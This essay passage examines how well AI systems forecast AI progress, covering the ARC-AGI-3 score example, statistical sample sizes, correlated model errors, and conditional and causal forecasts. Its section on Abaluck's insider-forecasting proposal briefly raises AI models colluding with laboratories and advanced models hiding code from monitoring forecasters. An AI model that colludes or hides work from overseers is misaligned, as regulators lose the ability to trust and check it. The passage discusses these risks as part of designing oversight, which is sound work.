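That argument covers AI capabilities but not their consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI develops, and that trend lines can't predict them. Its main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would give way to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents. But it predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as described. A later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that China would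 centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Two scenarios are a small sample, and both were written by people, including Kokotajlo, rather than by AI. AI forecasters have had far more practice on elections and wars than the scenario writers. Still, Good Judgment reports that many forecasters in the LEAP survey think AI does well where data are plentiful, as in sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, expect that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, more capable models won't be able to forecast politics much further ahead.

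### The ARC-AGI-3 example

A model's knowledge of the AI frontier is always out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how much this can matter. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

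Suppose that in April someone asked a model with training data up to January 2026 to predict the best score in November. The model could not have learned the launch results in training, so without search it would have had to guess the starting point. With search, it could have looked them up. But the test had only one round of results, which was not enough to show how fast scores would rise. The model would have had to estimate the pace from older benchmarks, which its training data covered only up to January.

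A rough calculation shows the cost of getting the pace wrong. Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. One simple curve with this shape assumes that

log(score / (1 − score))

rises by the same amount every month. Going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months requires a rise of 0.68 a month. The next table shows what a forecaster who knew the starting score would have predicted with slower rates.

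| Assumed pace | Predicted score in November |
|---|---|
| Actual pace | 70% |
| Three quarters of it | 38% |
| Half of it | 13% |
| A quarter of it | 4% |

So a model could find the right starting score and still be wrong by 57 points if it forecast half the actual pace. Nobody seems to have tested whether models make errors this large. The late dates models gave in Wu and colleagues' study are only weak evidence that they do.

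A better harness might fix much of this by giving the model an up-to-date history of scores on many benchmarks and having a statistical program fit the curve. Using a statistical program is probably wise, because *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no established evidence that language models extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised programs. The survey cites one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. The language model would still have to choose which older benchmarks the new one resembles, and with ARC-AGI-3 that choice would have largely determined the forecast.

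The wording of the question matters too. Because GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a question about whether any model would "solve" ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would have had two defensible answers.

### What search can't reach

Search finds only published information, and developers can know a new model's results well before they publish them. For part of the five months between Claude Fable 5's training cutoff and its release, Anthropic's staff may have had benchmark scores that no outside forecaster could look up.

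Lack of access to AI companies' private information matters most for short-term forecasts. A five-month delay before that information became public would cover most of a six-month forecast but only a twelfth of a five-year one. Private plans for computing power or new training methods could remain useful for longer. Human forecasters outside the companies face the same limit, so it doesn't make AI forecasts any worse than theirs.

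There is some indirect evidence that inside information helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while experts and especially superforecasters expected too little progress. The leaders may have known more, or they may have been optimistic as usual and progress happened to be fast.

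In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. A government agency or its contractor would run several different models in a secure environment with no outgoing connections. The models would output only probabilities and, for regulators, sealed explanations. The laboratories would not know which models were in use, as a protection against collusion.

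Abaluck would first test whether forecasts made with inside access are more accurate than public ones on questions that resolve soon, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. A further test would use measures related to catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Forecasters could try to predict the speedup for larger networks and later models.

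The proposal has no trial results yet. It also depends on laboratories handing over complete records, which Abaluck would enforce with audits and penalties. Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code from the forecasters.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose we want to know whether one forecaster is better than another by 0.02 Brier points. We score both on the same questions and take the difference on each one. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions we need is

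*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Real difference | Standard deviation 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 questions | 440 | 790 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 71 | 130 |
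| 0.10 | 8 | 18 | 31 |

Large differences therefore show up quickly, and forecasts of AI progress may well differ a lot. But the formula requires independent questions, and the outcomes of questions about AI progress tend to be correlated. If a new training method raises scores on mathematics, programming and science tests at once, the forecaster who expected fast progress does better on the questions about all three.

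When the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 440 questions are worth 19, and no number of questions is worth more than 20. A test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year doesn't solve this. Researchers need questions from several periods, and for three-year forecasts that takes a very long time. By then, developers will also have replaced the models under test.

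For rare catastrophes, even the outcome may be little help in judging which forecast was better. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 differ fivefold, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If no such catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will be 0.0002 and 0.0056, a difference of about 0.005 on one question after 24 years.

Agreement among models can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' answers to a question about this risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The models' average was 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates. The models may agree because they learned from similar text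 and are repeating a figure that is common in it.

Shared errors also limit how much an ensemble can improve accuracy. If four models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. AIRO's four models at launch came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers can at least check whether a set of related forecasts is consistent. For example, the chance of an event by 2050 can't be lower than its chance by 2030. An inconsistency means that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but forecasts that pass these checks could still all be wrong.

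### Conditional and causal forecasts

Many decisions about AI depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a government passes a certain law. Conditional forecasts can also link near-term events to long-range outcomes. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop "conditional trees", which are meant to identify near-term events that would greatly change a long-range forecast of AI risk. People can then update that forecast once they see whether those events happen.

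The experts Alexander consulted expect AI's weakness on conditional questions to fade gradually, and the institute expects better measurements within months. Testing this weakness takes many questions, because a conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, getting 440 scored questions requires starting with about 2,200.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose a government is more likely to pass a safety law when there are already signs of danger:

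| Situation | Chance of situation | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The law reduces the risk by a third in both situations. But the correct conditional forecasts are a 16% chance of an accident if the law passes and 5% if it doesn't, because the law mostly passes when the situation is already dangerous. The causal comparison favors the law, since passing it in every case would lower the overall risk from 11% to 7%.

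AIRO's models forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, for March 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Holding the score down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor, because a world with a higher score might also have more investment and weaker regulation.

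One solution is to add the background conditions to the question, as the table does with signs of danger. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The forecaster still has to think of the right conditions. FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of Alexander's July post, but there are no studies of how well this kind of forecast works.

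Causal forecasts are hard to test because researchers can't rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position and replay many times with one thing changed, to measure the true effect of that change. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. That is a reasonable starting assumption, although AI policy lacks the fixed rules of a game.

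### Forecasts that change the outcome

If laboratories or governments act on a forecast, they may change the event it predicts. Abaluck wants forecasts to have this effect. Regulators would pause development when the forecast risk passed a set level, until the risk fell again. The forecast would serve its purpose if a laboratory became more cautious to avoid a pause.

Such a system would be hard to score, however. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance of disaster, the government stops the project, and no disaster follows. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0001 that a less useful forecast of 1% would get.

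Abaluck's forecasts avoid this error because they assume that the project goes ahead. If the government stops it, the question is void and the forecast isn't scored. But then only projects with low forecasts go ahead, so the system's record would show missed disasters but never false alarms. Testing the same models on frequent events, such as minor security incidents, would help if skill at forecasting these carries over to disasters.

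Forecasts can also discourage people from trying to change an outcome. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in Alexander's circle were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. If funders had withdrawn because of the forecasts, a treaty would have become less likely. The forecasts also did not estimate how much the funders' money could raise the probability.

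In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries about who controls the forecasts, because predictions are often attempts to shape events and powerful companies own the systems. When the forecasts are about AI progress, they are also about those companies. Harford adds that planning exercises are useful partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. A government that buys AI forecasts for $8 each would have to organise that discussion separately.
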